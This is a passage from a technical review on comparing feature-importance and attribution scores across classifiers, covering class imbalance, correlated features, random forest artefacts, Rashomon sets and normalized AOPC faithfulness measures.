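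In *Interpretability of the random forest model under class imbalance*, Dube and Verster (2024) started with 10,000 bank customers, about 20% of whom had left, and duplicated the leavers' records to raise their share to roughly 30%, 40% and 50%. The order of the features by SHAP value changed between 20% and 40%, then stayed the same. The SHAP values became smaller as the classes became more equal, the opposite of what happens in the example classifier and the online tutorial. The curves relating individual features to the average prediction kept their overall shape.

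These results are hard to interpret because several things changed at once. Dube and Verster resampled before splitting the data into training and test sets, so the class mix changed in both, and copies of the same customer could appear in both. The forests also used class weights. In a second dataset, on fraud, Dube and Verster multiplied the number of fraudulent transactions by about 15, and the predicted probability of fraud in their worked example rose from 3.5% to 97%. A shift in the intercept alone would have raised it to about 36%. The rest of the increase may have come from the forest memorising copies of fraudulent transactions.

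In *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024) made data on UK mortgages from 2016 to 2020 progressively more imbalanced. SHAP explanations became less stable as the imbalance grew, as did those from LIME, a method that explains one prediction by fitting a simple model around it. They found similar results on two public credit datasets. *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring* (2025) extends this type of test from random forests and boosted trees to logistic regression and neural networks.

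### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Zewen Liu compared the overall rankings of models trained with and without SMOTE, the credit-scoring researchers studied the stability of explanations, and K-IPO's tau compares rankings of the data. An overall ranking can stay almost the same while the explanations for individual applicants vary a lot, because averaging over many applicants cancels much of this variation.

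The number of positives probably matters more than their share, as it did in *Model interpretability*. At the most extreme imbalance, the smallest dataset had about 5 positives and the largest about 50, and the rescaled SHAP values separated useful from useless features much better in the largest. The credit data behind the correlation of 0.96 had 300 positives before any resampling. If making the mortgage data more imbalanced also meant keeping fewer defaulters, some of the instability may have come from having so few defaulters rather than from the imbalance itself.

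As with the random forest simulations, a cleaner experiment would keep the number of positives fixed while adding negatives. It would also retrain each model several times at the same class balance, because a rank correlation of 0.96 between models with and without SMOTE is little evidence that SMOTE changed the attributions if those repeated runs agree no better.

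## How much of a difference comes from the number of inputs, the size of the model, the sample or chance?

Matching the output scale and the class balance removes two reasons classifiers get different scores for the same feature, but others remain. One classifier may have more inputs or more trees, the scores may come from samples of different sizes, or training may by chance have produced a different but equally accurate model.

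### Shares and the number of inputs

A feature's share of the total attribution tends to fall as a model gets more inputs. In a model with ten equally useful features, each gets a share of 0.10, and in a model with a hundred, each gets 0.01. The lower share is accurate, since the second model does depend less on each feature, but it doesn't show whether a feature matters more than is typical for its model. To measure that, we can multiply the share by the number of inputs, which is the same as dividing it by the model's average share. The result is 1 for every feature in both models.

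This ratio is easy to inflate. If we add 90 columns that the first model ignores, the shares of the useful features stay at 0.10 but the ratio jumps from 1 to 10, although every prediction is the same as before. A better yardstick is the effective number of features:

effective number = 1 / (sum of the squared shares).

The effective number of features equals the actual number when all the shares are equal, and features with a share of zero don't affect it. A model with shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 has an effective number of 2.8.

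| Model | Share of one useful feature | Share × number of inputs | Share × effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 useful features | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 useful features | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 useful, 90 ignored | 0.10 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 useful, 90 with slight effects | 0.069 | 6.9 | 1.4 |

In the last row, each useless column has a twentieth of the mean absolute attribution of a useful one, as might happen if the model has fitted some noise. Because absolute values can't cancel, these columns together account for 31% of the total, and the effective number roughly doubles to 20.6. The attributions of the ten useful features before division by the total haven't changed, which is another reason to report them alongside the shares.

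### Correlated features

As in the example with two identical columns, inputs that carry the same information share the attribution, and shuffling only one of them has a limited effect on performance. Splitting the weight of x equally among more copies reduces both each copy's attribution and the effect of shuffling it.

| Copies of x | Accuracy lost by shuffling one copy | Accuracy lost by shuffling all copies together | Mean absolute attribution of one copy |
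|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.341 | 0.341 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.341 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0.014 | 0.341 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.341 | 0.23 |

With ten copies, the attributions still add up to 2.33. The ten separate losses of accuracy add up to only 0.03, less than a tenth of what the classifier would lose without any of the copies. A hospital that records ten similar blood pressure readings could therefore conclude that its model barely uses blood pressure, while a hospital that records one could reach the opposite conclusion about an equivalent model.

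*Computational Resource Optimisation in Feature Selection under Class Imbalance Conditions* handles correlated features by clustering them by rank correlation and keeping one from each cluster. In a dataset on damage to composite materials, this reduced nine features to four. That is reasonable for feature selection, but it means training a new model on the four remaining features. To compare two existing classifiers, it makes more sense to define the same groups of features for both and shuffle each group as a block.

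Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version of model reliance, which measures only the information in a feature that the other features don't supply. If features are exact copies of each other, it would show no reliance on any of them. It helps in deciding whether to keep collecting a measurement, but it would be a misleading description of how much the classifier uses blood pressure.

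### Two artefacts of random forests

Random forests have a built-in score called impurity importance, which adds up how much the splits on a feature separate the classes in the training data. It favours features with many different values, because these give a tree more places to split and so more chances to separate the classes by luck.

A training set might contain four examples, two from each class, and two features unrelated to the class. The usual measure of impurity, twice the product of the class shares, would then start at 0.5.

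- The first feature is "yes" for two examples and "no" for the other two, so it allows only one split. A third of the time this happens to separate the classes perfectly, which lowers the impurity to 0. Otherwise it achieves nothing. The average reduction is 0.167.
- The second feature has a different value for each example, so the tree can choose the best of three splits. It also separates the classes perfectly a third of the time. Otherwise, the tree can still split off a single example, which lowers the impurity by 0.167. The average reduction is 0.278.

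The second feature scores two-thirds higher, although both are useless. For the same reason, a model that receives age in years can appear to rely more on age than one that receives it in two bands, even if age is irrelevant in both. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) demonstrated this bias. Scoring the features on examples left out of training removes most of it, since lucky splits don't help with new examples.

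The other artefact affects permutation importance when software divides it by its standard error. A forest's permutation importance is an average over its trees, and the standard error of an average shrinks as the number of trees grows:

z-score = average loss per tree / (standard deviation across trees / √number of trees).

If shuffling a feature lowers each tree's accuracy by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10, the z-score is 2 for a forest of 100 trees and 10 for a forest of 2,500, even though the trees depend on the feature equally in both. Strobl and Zeileis (2008) criticised significance tests based on this score in *Danger: High power!*, because the user chooses the number of trees and can make the result as strong as they like. The z-score is therefore useless for comparing forests of different sizes, and researchers should compare the average losses in accuracy instead.

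### Null importance

A more general way to remove such artefacts is to find out what score a feature would get if it were unrelated to the class. This is its null importance. Altmann, Toloşi and colleagues (2010) proposed the following approach in *Permutation importance*:

1. Train the model and record each feature's score.
2. Shuffle the class labels. This breaks every link between the features and the class but preserves the class shares and the correlations among the features.
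3. Train a new model on the shuffled labels with the same settings, and record the scores again.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times, so that each feature has its own distribution of null scores.
5. Compare the original score with that distribution.

Suppose two hospitals train forests and compute the impurity importance of age. To compare the scores, we can subtract the average null score, and we can then also divide by the standard deviation of the null scores.

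| | Age in years | Age in two bands |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.080 | 0.045 |
| Average null score | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Standard deviation of null scores | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Raw score minus average | 0.030 | 0.035 |
| Divided by the standard deviation | 3.0 | 7.0 |

Age's raw score is almost twice as high in the first forest, but most of that score is what an irrelevant feature would get. After this null score is subtracted, age matters slightly more in the second forest. Dividing by the standard deviation of the null scores makes the gap look much larger, mainly because those scores vary less at the second hospital, so subtraction is better for comparing reliance.

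The correction matters most for scores that can't be negative, such as impurity importance and mean absolute attributions. Permutation importance on held-out data averages about zero for a useless feature, so there is little to subtract.

Shuffling the labels also leaves the new models with nothing real to learn from any feature, so they may fit more noise than the original did. An alternative is to add a shuffled copy of each feature to the data, as Janitza and colleagues did with their RNA data. The model is then trained on the real features and the useless copies together, so it can still learn from the real ones. But the copies lose their correlations with the other features, and they double the number of inputs.

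### Evidence of reliance and the amount of reliance

A score can be clearly different from zero and still be tiny. Suppose shuffling a feature changes 3.0% of a classifier's answers from right to wrong and 2.5% from wrong to right, for a net accuracy loss of 0.005. With 1,000 test examples, the standard error is 0.0074, so the loss could easily be chance. With 100,000 examples, the standard error is 0.00074, so the same loss is almost seven standard errors from zero, even though the classifier relies on the feature no more than before.

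Suppose another hospital tests its classifier on only 100 patients. Shuffling the feature turns 14 right answers into wrong ones and 4 wrong answers into right ones. The net loss is 0.10, twenty times that of the first classifier. But its standard error is 0.041, so the loss is only 2.4 standard errors from zero. A researcher who compared p-values would conclude that the first classifier relies more on the feature. It's better to report each loss with a confidence interval and compare the losses themselves.

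### What smaller samples do to the scores

In *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data*, Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues (2024) asked whether an inaccurate model's feature ranking can be trusted. They created three synthetic datasets, each with 10,000 examples and 20 independent features whose weights were proportional to 1, 2, 3, ..., 20. They trained random forests and ranked the features by impurity importance, averaged over 100 resamples of the data. They then made the models worse by either cutting the number of examples or removing features, starting with the most important.

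Lee and colleagues found that cutting examples and removing features both lowered the AUC, but only cutting examples changed the feature ranking. As they cut examples, the ranks shifted slowly at first, then quickly once the AUC fell below about 0.8. When they removed features, the remaining ones kept their order even at an AUC between 0.6 and 0.7.

Their explanation is that telling two features apart requires particular examples. In a simplified version with yes-or-no features, the model needs at least one example that has the first feature without the second and one that has the second without the first. These examples help only if the difference between the two features would change the class. Among d examples that meet this last condition, the probability of finding both types is

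1 − 2 × (3/4)^d + (1/2)^d.

This value is 0.13 for two examples and 0.89 for ten. The closer two features are in importance, the fewer examples meet the condition, so the order of such features is the first to become unreliable when data are scarce.

The results were less clear on six real medical datasets, which had between 198 and 1,569 patients. Removing features preserved the ranking better than removing patients in three datasets and worse in the other three. The difference was statistically significant in only two datasets, one in each direction. Real features overlap, so removing one can change the importance of those that remain. When Lee and colleagues deleted highly correlated features first, removing features did relatively better in 16 of 20 comparisons.

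This suggests that the cause of low accuracy matters when comparing classifiers. A model that is weak because nobody measured the best predictors may still rank the others correctly, but the ranking is probably unreliable if the model is weak because it had few training examples. Even a stable ranking can be biased, since Lee and colleagues measured agreement with the ranking from the full data, and impurity importance could be wrong in the same way in both.

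*Computational Resource Optimisation* compared the scores themselves instead of their ranks. It measured the drop in AUC after shuffling, using between 10% and 100% of the examples in five large imbalanced datasets. The scores varied more in smaller samples, most for support vector machines (classifiers that draw a boundary using the examples closest to it) and least for LightGBM. LightGBM and random forests gave roughly the same scores with half the data as with all of it. The evidence consists of plots, with no numerical measure of the variation. The datasets had at least 45,000 examples, so even a 10% sample was larger than any of the medical datasets above.

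Some differences between models in that study were far too large to be sampling noise. In the diabetes data, shuffling body mass index lowered LightGBM's AUC by 0.080 but raised the support vector machine's by 0.073, and both changes varied very little across repeats.

### Equally good models that rely on different features

Even with plenty of data, models that perform equally well may rely on different features. Suppose the example classifier receives x as two identical columns. Its log-odds depend only on the sum of the two weights, so the weight can be all on the first column, all on the second, or split between them without changing the predictions. But depending on the split, its model reliance on the first column ranges from 1 (no reliance) to 3.15 (all its information comes from that column).

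The Rashomon set is the set of all models that perform nearly as well as the best one. Given a class of models, a reference model and a tolerance, it contains every model in the class whose expected loss exceeds the reference model's by no more than the tolerance. Fisher and colleagues define "model class reliance" as the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in this set. For the first of the two columns, with non-negative weights and a tolerance of zero, this range is 1 to 3.15.

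Researchers can use the range to draw conclusions about a model they can't inspect. Fisher and colleagues used it to study COMPAS, whose predictions were public but whose workings were not. They assumed that their class of models contained at least one accurate imitation of COMPAS that relied on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, though not necessarily COMPAS itself. Under that assumption, the range must include COMPAS's own reliance on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and their potential proxies were probably not the dominant factors in its scores.

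The width of the range depends on the tolerance. A tolerance of 0.01 is 5% of the loss for a model with an error rate of 0.20, but half the loss for a model with an error rate of 0.02. Anyone comparing ranges from two datasets therefore has to decide whether the tolerance should be the same in absolute terms or relative to the best loss. The range is also difficult to calculate. Fisher and colleagues give procedures for some types of linear and kernel-based models, but describe the problem as open for neural networks.

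The range of a feature's importance across good models can also change with the sample. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 resamples with replacement from a dataset of 124 observations. The number of good models varied from ten to over ten thousand. In one resample, a feature's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, so some good models didn't use it at all. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which would make the feature essential.

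Their solution is to combine the resamples into one distribution:

1. Draw a resample and find its Rashomon set.
2. Calculate the feature's importance in every model in the set.
3. For each possible value of importance, record the share of models at or below it.
4. Repeat for many resamples and average the shares.

Each resample counts equally, however many good models it has. Suppose one resample has 10 good models, and the feature's importance is at most 0.1 in 2 of them. Another has 10,000, and the importance is at most 0.1 in 8,000 of them. The shares are 0.2 and 0.8, so the distribution's value at 0.1 is their average, 0.5. Pooling all the models would give about 0.80, because nearly all of them come from the second resample.

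The result gives a median and an interquartile range, which are easier to compare between two datasets than the extremes. However, within each resample the method counts every good model equally, while a real training algorithm may heavily favour some of them. The method also requires the full Rashomon set, which researchers can compute for only a few kinds of model, such as small decision trees.

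Restricting the set to one kind of model may also understate the variation. In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) searched across several kinds of model and their settings for those that perform nearly as well as the best. They found that feature importance can vary substantially between kinds of model, and questioned the common practice of interpreting data through only one kind.

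### The Attribution Impossibility

Three independent researchers recently claimed that this problem has no complete solution. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider three properties of a feature ranking:

- It is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's importance scores do.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
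- It is complete if it decides every pair of features, with no ties.

Their theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, one model gives the first a higher score and another model gives the second a higher score. No ranking can then be complete, stable and faithful. A complete ranking must place one of the two features above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models. The order then contradicts the scores of one model, so the ranking isn't faithful to that model.

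The theorem is correct but follows almost directly from the definitions, as the researchers partly acknowledge when they call the proof deliberately simple. If two models disagree about an order, no single order can match both. The proof doesn't use correlation, and correlation matters only because it makes disagreement more likely. So the practical question is how often retrained models disagree.

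The abstract describes the ranking of correlated features as a coin flip, but this is true only if the features are also equally important. The paper's own formula makes this clear:

flip rate ≈ Φ(−gap / spread).

Here the gap is the difference between the two features' average scores, the spread is the standard deviation of that difference across retrained models, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With no gap, the order flips half the time. With a gap equal to the spread, it flips 16% of the time, and with a gap twice the spread, 2%.

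The experiments support this narrower reading. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons between boosted-tree models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance, swapped in only 2%. In loan data from Lending Club, Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs, with correlations of up to 0.86, and none was unstable.

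In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one pair of features whose order flipped more than 10% of the time. This is a reason for caution about published rankings, but it doesn't mean that most pairs in those datasets are unstable. Part of the instability comes from the test data. In the main breast cancer experiment, each model had its own split into training and test sets, and 162 of 435 pairs were unstable. When the models shared the same data and differed only in their random seeds, 102 were unstable.

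For neural networks on the same dataset, the researchers separated the effect of retraining from errors in the attributions. When they explained one network 20 times, each time with a different random set of 50 reference examples, 47 of the 435 pairs were unstable. With 200 reference examples, 18 were unstable. Across 20 retrained networks, 380 were unstable, so most of the disagreement in that experiment came from differences between the networks.

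The size of the model matters too. On synthetic data with a correlation of 0.9 within each group of features, boosted trees tended to favour whichever feature the first tree chose. That feature got about 2.0 times as many splits as the others in its group when each tree had one split, 1.3 times as many when trees were three levels deep, and 2.5 times as many at ten levels. Two boosted models of different depths can therefore differ in how evenly they use correlated features. Random forests should use them more evenly, because they train each tree independently.

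#### Class imbalance and instability

Caraker and colleagues also tested whether class imbalance makes rankings less stable. They generated two groups of five features, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group, which gave 20 within-group pairs. They trained 30 models at each class balance.

| Positives to negatives | Pairs whose order flipped more than 10% of the time |
|---|---|
| 1:1 | 7 of 20 |
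| 1:3 | 19 of 20 |
| 1:5, 1:10 and 1:20 | 20 of 20 |

They suggest that with fewer positives, the data rule out fewer models. But if the total number of examples stayed the same, the experiment can't separate the effect of a low share of positives from that of a low number of them, which is also a weakness of the random forest simulations. The result also concerns only the order of features that carry much the same information, so it doesn't show that the models' reliance on each group as a whole became less stable.

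#### What the theorem leaves open

The paper concludes that researchers must choose between a ranking from a single model, which is unstable, and an average over many models, which must leave equally important features tied. Its proof covers only methods that output a definite ranking, not those that output intervals or probabilities, so the theorem does not apply when a researcher reports each feature's score with an interval around it.

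The theorem also does not prevent a comparison between two particular classifiers. Each has a definite reliance on x, which we can measure without ranking x against anything else. The theorem is relevant when someone generalises from one trained model to all the models the same procedure could have produced.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the mean absolute SHAP values of at least 25 retrained models. For the two measures of tumour size, this reduced the flip rate only from 45% to 30%. They report that averages of 50 models never flipped, but this is probably because the experiment had only 50 models, so every average of 50 contained the same ones. By their formula, averages of 50 fresh models should still flip about 14% of the time, and reducing that to 5% would take about 120 models. The two features differ so little that it would be more sensible to report them as a group.

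### How many models a comparison needs

If a hospital wants to know which of two deployed classifiers relies more on age, it can measure both on the same patients without retraining either. A claim about two kinds of classifier, such as small and large networks, requires several trained models of each kind.

Suppose shuffling a feature lowers accuracy by an average of 0.100 in the small networks and 0.080 in the large ones, and the standard deviation between retrained networks is 0.020 for both sizes. If we train only one network of each size, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.028, so there is a 24% chance the large network will appear to rely more on the feature. If we train more networks and observe the same averages and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.020 difference narrows as follows.

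| Networks of each kind | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.009 to 0.049 |
| 10 | 0.001 to 0.039 |
| 25 | 0.009 to 0.031 |
| 123 | 0.015 to 0.025 |

The number needed depends on the aim. Caraker and colleagues give a formula for ordering two features correctly 95% of the time, and the same arithmetic works for two kinds of classifier:

number of models = 2.71 × (spread / gap)².

The difference between the two kinds of network is 0.020 and the spread is 0.028, so six networks of each kind are enough to get the direction of the difference right 95% of the time. We would need 17 of each for an 80% chance that the 95% interval excludes zero, and 123 of each to estimate the difference to within 0.005.

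Researchers usually don't know the spread in advance. Caraker and colleagues suggest estimating it from five models, but if the scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times that estimate. Because the formula squares the spread, the required number of models could be anywhere from about a third to about eight times the calculated number. It's safer to recalculate the interval as more models become available.

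Training more models doesn't reduce the error that comes from the test set. In the earlier example with a net loss of 0.10, the standard error with 1,000 test examples would be 0.013, more than half the difference between the small and large networks. Testing all the networks on the same examples cancels part of this error. The interval also has to include the rest, which can be estimated by resampling the test examples.

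The retrained models also need a source of random variation. When Caraker and colleagues turned off the random sampling of rows and columns in XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, all 50 seeds produced identical rankings. The spread across such runs would be zero, so even a tiny difference in a comparison would look certain. Resampling the training data would show how much the scores depend on the particular examples used to train each model.

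## Can the accuracy of attributions themselves be compared across models?

An attribution method can be accurate for one model and inaccurate for another. Suppose a symptom gets a large attribution in a small network and a small attribution in a large one. The large network may rely on the symptom less, or its attributions may not accurately reflect how it works. Researchers call an attribution faithful if it accurately reflects the model's behaviour on a given input. Before comparing two models' attributions, we would like to know that they are about equally faithful, but the most common measure of faithfulness depends on the model.

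### Removing inputs in order of attribution

The usual test removes a model's inputs one by one in the order of their attributions and tracks the output. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average change in output over all the steps:

AOPC = (1/N) × the sum, for i = 1 to N, of (output on the full input − output with the first i inputs removed).

N is the number of inputs, such as the words in a review. For a text classifier, "removing" a word usually means replacing it with a mask, a placeholder for a hidden word.

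Comprehensiveness is the AOPC when we remove the inputs with the highest attributions first. A high value is good, because the output should fall early. Sufficiency is the AOPC when we remove those with the lowest attributions first, so a low value is good, because the output should fall little until we remove the important inputs.

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows that perfect attributions can get different scores in different models. It compares two linear models, each with four inputs that are either 0 or 1. When all four inputs are 1, both models output 1, and the correct attribution of each input is its weight.

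- With weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, removing the inputs from the largest weight to the smallest lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The comprehensiveness is the average, 0.75.
- With weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, so the comprehensiveness is 0.90.

The sufficiency scores are 0.50 and 0.35. Both sets of attributions are exactly right, but the second model's attributions score better on both measures, only because that model gets most of its output from one input.

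Interactions between inputs also matter. Edin and colleagues compare a model that outputs 0.7 if x₁ or x₂ is present, plus 0.3 if x₃ or x₄ is present, with one that requires both inputs in each pair. Removing x₁ from the OR model changes nothing while x₂ is present, but removing either input from the AND model lowers the output by 0.7. Because the weights no longer give the correct attributions, Edin and colleagues tried every order of removal and recorded the lowest and highest AOPC.

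| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| Linear, weights 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.350 | 0.900 |
| OR | 0.325 | 0.600 |
| AND | 0.650 | 0.925 |

The worst possible order for the AND model has a higher comprehensiveness than the best possible order for the OR model.

Real language models differ just as much. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that had compared AOPC scores across models without accounting for this difference in maximum scores.

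### Rescaling between the limits

Their solution, Normalized AOPC, places each score between the lowest and highest scores possible for that model and input:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest AOPC) / (highest AOPC − lowest AOPC).

The correct attributions for both linear models now get a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0. (The equation in the paper subtracts the highest score in the numerator, which would give values from −1 to 0. This is apparently a slip, since the paper's algorithm subtracts the lowest.)

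Finding the limits is the hard part. The exact version tries every order of removing the words, and a text of 12 words has 479 million orders. AOPC depends only on which words are missing at each step, so checking the 4,096 subsets of those words should be enough to find the exact limits. But the number of subsets doubles with every extra word, so this wouldn't work for long texts either.

For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds up orders one removal at a time and keeps only the best few at each step. They double the number kept (the beam size) until the limits stop changing.

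A beam search that keeps too few candidates can miss the best removal order. Suppose a model outputs 0.6 if x₁ or x₂ is present, plus 0.2 for x₃ and 0.2 for x₄. The best order removes x₁ and x₂ first and has an AOPC of 0.60. A search that keeps only one candidate starts with x₃ or x₄, because removing x₁ or x₂ alone has no effect, and it reaches only 0.50. The lowest possible AOPC is 0.40, so if 0.50 is used as the maximum, the best order gets a normalized score of 2 instead of 1.

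This may be what happened with AG-News, a dataset of news articles. It needed a beam size of 1,000, although its texts are fairly short, while 5 was enough for the other four datasets. Edin and colleagues suspect that some of its words affect the output only when removed together.

Beam search needs roughly B × N² runs of the model for a text of N inputs, where B is the beam size, while plain AOPC needs N. With a beam size of 5, BERT took about a minute on one A100 GPU for a text of 100 inputs and about ten minutes for a text of 512. A thousand of the longer texts would take about a week, but researchers can reuse the limits that beam search finds for every attribution method they test on the same model.

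### How normalization changed the rankings

Edin and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on twelve language models and five datasets. They ranked the models and the methods by AOPC and again by normalized AOPC, then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the rankings agreed. A tau of 1 means that no pair changed order.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
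|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

In nine of the ten comparisons, normalization changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of methods. For sufficiency on SST-2, a tau of 0.43 means more than a quarter of the model pairs swapped order. The tau for AG-News is lower, at 0.25, but less reliable because only three of the models were trained on that dataset.

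Normalizing changes the ranking of methods little because all methods share the same limits on a given model and input. Rescaling therefore preserves their order on each text and changes only how much each text counts in the average. Edin and colleagues consider plain AOPC good enough for ranking methods within one model, but recommend normalizing when comparing models, even if they differ only in their random seed.

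Large differences between models remained after normalization. On Yelp, the best attribution method had a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB. Edin and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa fits the methods' assumptions less well, such as the assumption that features act independently.

### What normalization leaves uncorrected

The scale itself could also account for part of such a gap, because a random order doesn't get the same normalized score in every model.

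| Model | Average AOPC of a random order | Normalized |
|---|---|---|
| Either linear model | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| OR | 0.417 | 0.33 |
| AND | 0.833 | 0.67 |

A comprehensiveness of 0.5 would be better than guessing for the OR model but worse than guessing for the AND model. As with accuracy, we could correct for chance by measuring from the random score instead of the lowest score. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, already computes AOPC for random orders. It also removes an equal percentage of the features at each step, so long and short documents have the same number of steps.

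The normalized score also depends on how confident the model is. Suppose three inputs contribute 3, 2 and 1 to a classifier's log-odds, and an attribution method swaps the top two. Its normalized comprehensiveness is 0.75 if we measure the output in log-odds and 0.89 if we measure it in probabilities. If we multiply the log-odds by four, the score in probabilities rises to 1.00 even though the method makes the same mistake. This is because the classifier stays almost certain until only the weakest input is left. Calibrating both models first would make the comparison fairer.

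When a model uses all its inputs about equally, the limits are so close together that trivial errors in an attribution can change its score greatly. For a linear model with weights of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, an attribution that swaps the largest and smallest weights scores 0 instead of 1.

A more basic limitation is that AOPC uses only the order of the attributions. If a method gave the first linear model's inputs attributions of 0.02, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.94, it would still get a perfect score. So even if a method scores perfectly on two models, the sizes of their attributions may not be comparable. Another measure, infidelity, does test sizes, by taking the squared difference between the change in output that the attributions predict and the actual change. But it depends on the output scale, so multiplying a model's log-odds and attributions by four makes infidelity 16 times larger.

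Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They use the original versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which delete or keep a selected set of words in one step. In the OR model, deleting x₁ and x₂ lowers the output by 0.7, while deleting x₁ and x₃ doesn't lower it, so x₁ and x₂ are the better explanation by comprehensiveness. But keeping only x₁ and x₃ preserves the full output, while keeping only x₁ and x₂ loses 0.3, so x₁ and x₃ are better by sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of measure should depend on what the explanation claims about the model and on its purpose. Comprehensiveness is more suitable for measuring reliance, since it tests what happens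 when a feature is removed.

### Inputs the model has never seen

Masking words or deleting pixels, like shuffling, can produce inputs unlike any in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. The problem can differ between models. GPT-2 has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues had to replace words with its end-of-text marker, and they suspect that this disrupted the model even when the words were unimportant.

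Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, measured how unfamiliar colours affect tests that score attribution methods by deleting or inserting pixels. They set their networks' weights by hand, so they knew the correct attributions. The networks counted pixels of certain colours to find the most common one. Zhang and colleagues ranked attribution methods by their agreement with the correct attributions, then compared this ranking with those from the deletion and insertion tests. When the network ignored unfamiliar colours, the rank correlation was 0.61 for deletion and 0.42 for insertion. When unfamiliar colours made the network behave unpredictably, as they might in a trained network, the correlations fell to 0.47 and 0.02.

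*Back to the Baseline* (2025) tested more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, replacing deleted pixels with noise, a single value, nearby pixels or a filtered version of the image. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the choice of replacement.

One remedy is to train the model on incomplete inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines attributions as faithful only if they predict the effect of removing inputs and the model saw such altered inputs during training. Another remedy is to avoid masks. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) averages over every word or word fragment that could fill the gap, weighted by the probability the model gives it. This keeps the text plausible to the model, but two models will fill the same gap differently, so their attributions no longer measure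 the effect of the same change.

### Attributions describe larger image networks less well

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) designed a test for comparing attribution accuracy across image classifiers in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*. They divide each image into 16 patches, delete one patch at a time, and record how far the logit for the correct class falls. The score is the rank correlation between these drops and the total attribution in each patch. Multiplying the logits by a constant doesn't change the ranks, so an overconfident model gains no advantage. To get each network used to deleted patches, they first trained it further with a random patch missing from half the images. This barely changed accuracy on intact images, but for ResNet-50, a standard image network, accuracy with the most damaging patch removed rose from 42% to 54%.

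Attributions were less faithful in larger networks. Faithfulness scores fell as ResNets grew from 18 to 152 layers, and almost every method scored lower on a wider ResNet-50 than on the ordinary one. More accurate networks also tended to have less faithful attributions. Even on the ordinary ResNet-50, the best general-purpose method scored only 0.25, while BagNet-33, a network designed to be easy to explain, reached 0.80.

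This is a serious problem for comparing small and large classifiers by their attributions. If a large network's attributions are mostly noise, a cue may seem less important to it than to a small network even if both rely on the cue equally. But the test may understate how well attributions describe large networks. If a large network relies on the patches more evenly, they are harder to rank, and attribution errors of the same size would lower the correlation more. Deleting one patch at a time also misses reliance on patches that can substitute for each other, as in the OR model.

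### Models whose relative reliance is known

A more direct check is to apply an attribution method to two models when we already know which one relies more on a feature. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, covering every combination. They trained one network to classify the objects and another to classify the scenes, using the same images.

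A network that Zhang and colleagues trained on artificial images reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge, although the objects in the centre were also meant to matter. Yang and Kim therefore checked their networks by removing each feature.

| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |
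| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

With ten classes, guessing would be right 10% of the time, so each network depended completely on its own feature. Yang and Kim then rescaled each attribution map to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the values over the object's pixels. Their "model contrast score" is the object network's average minus the scene network's. Like normalizing to shares, the rescaling removes differences in overall strength.

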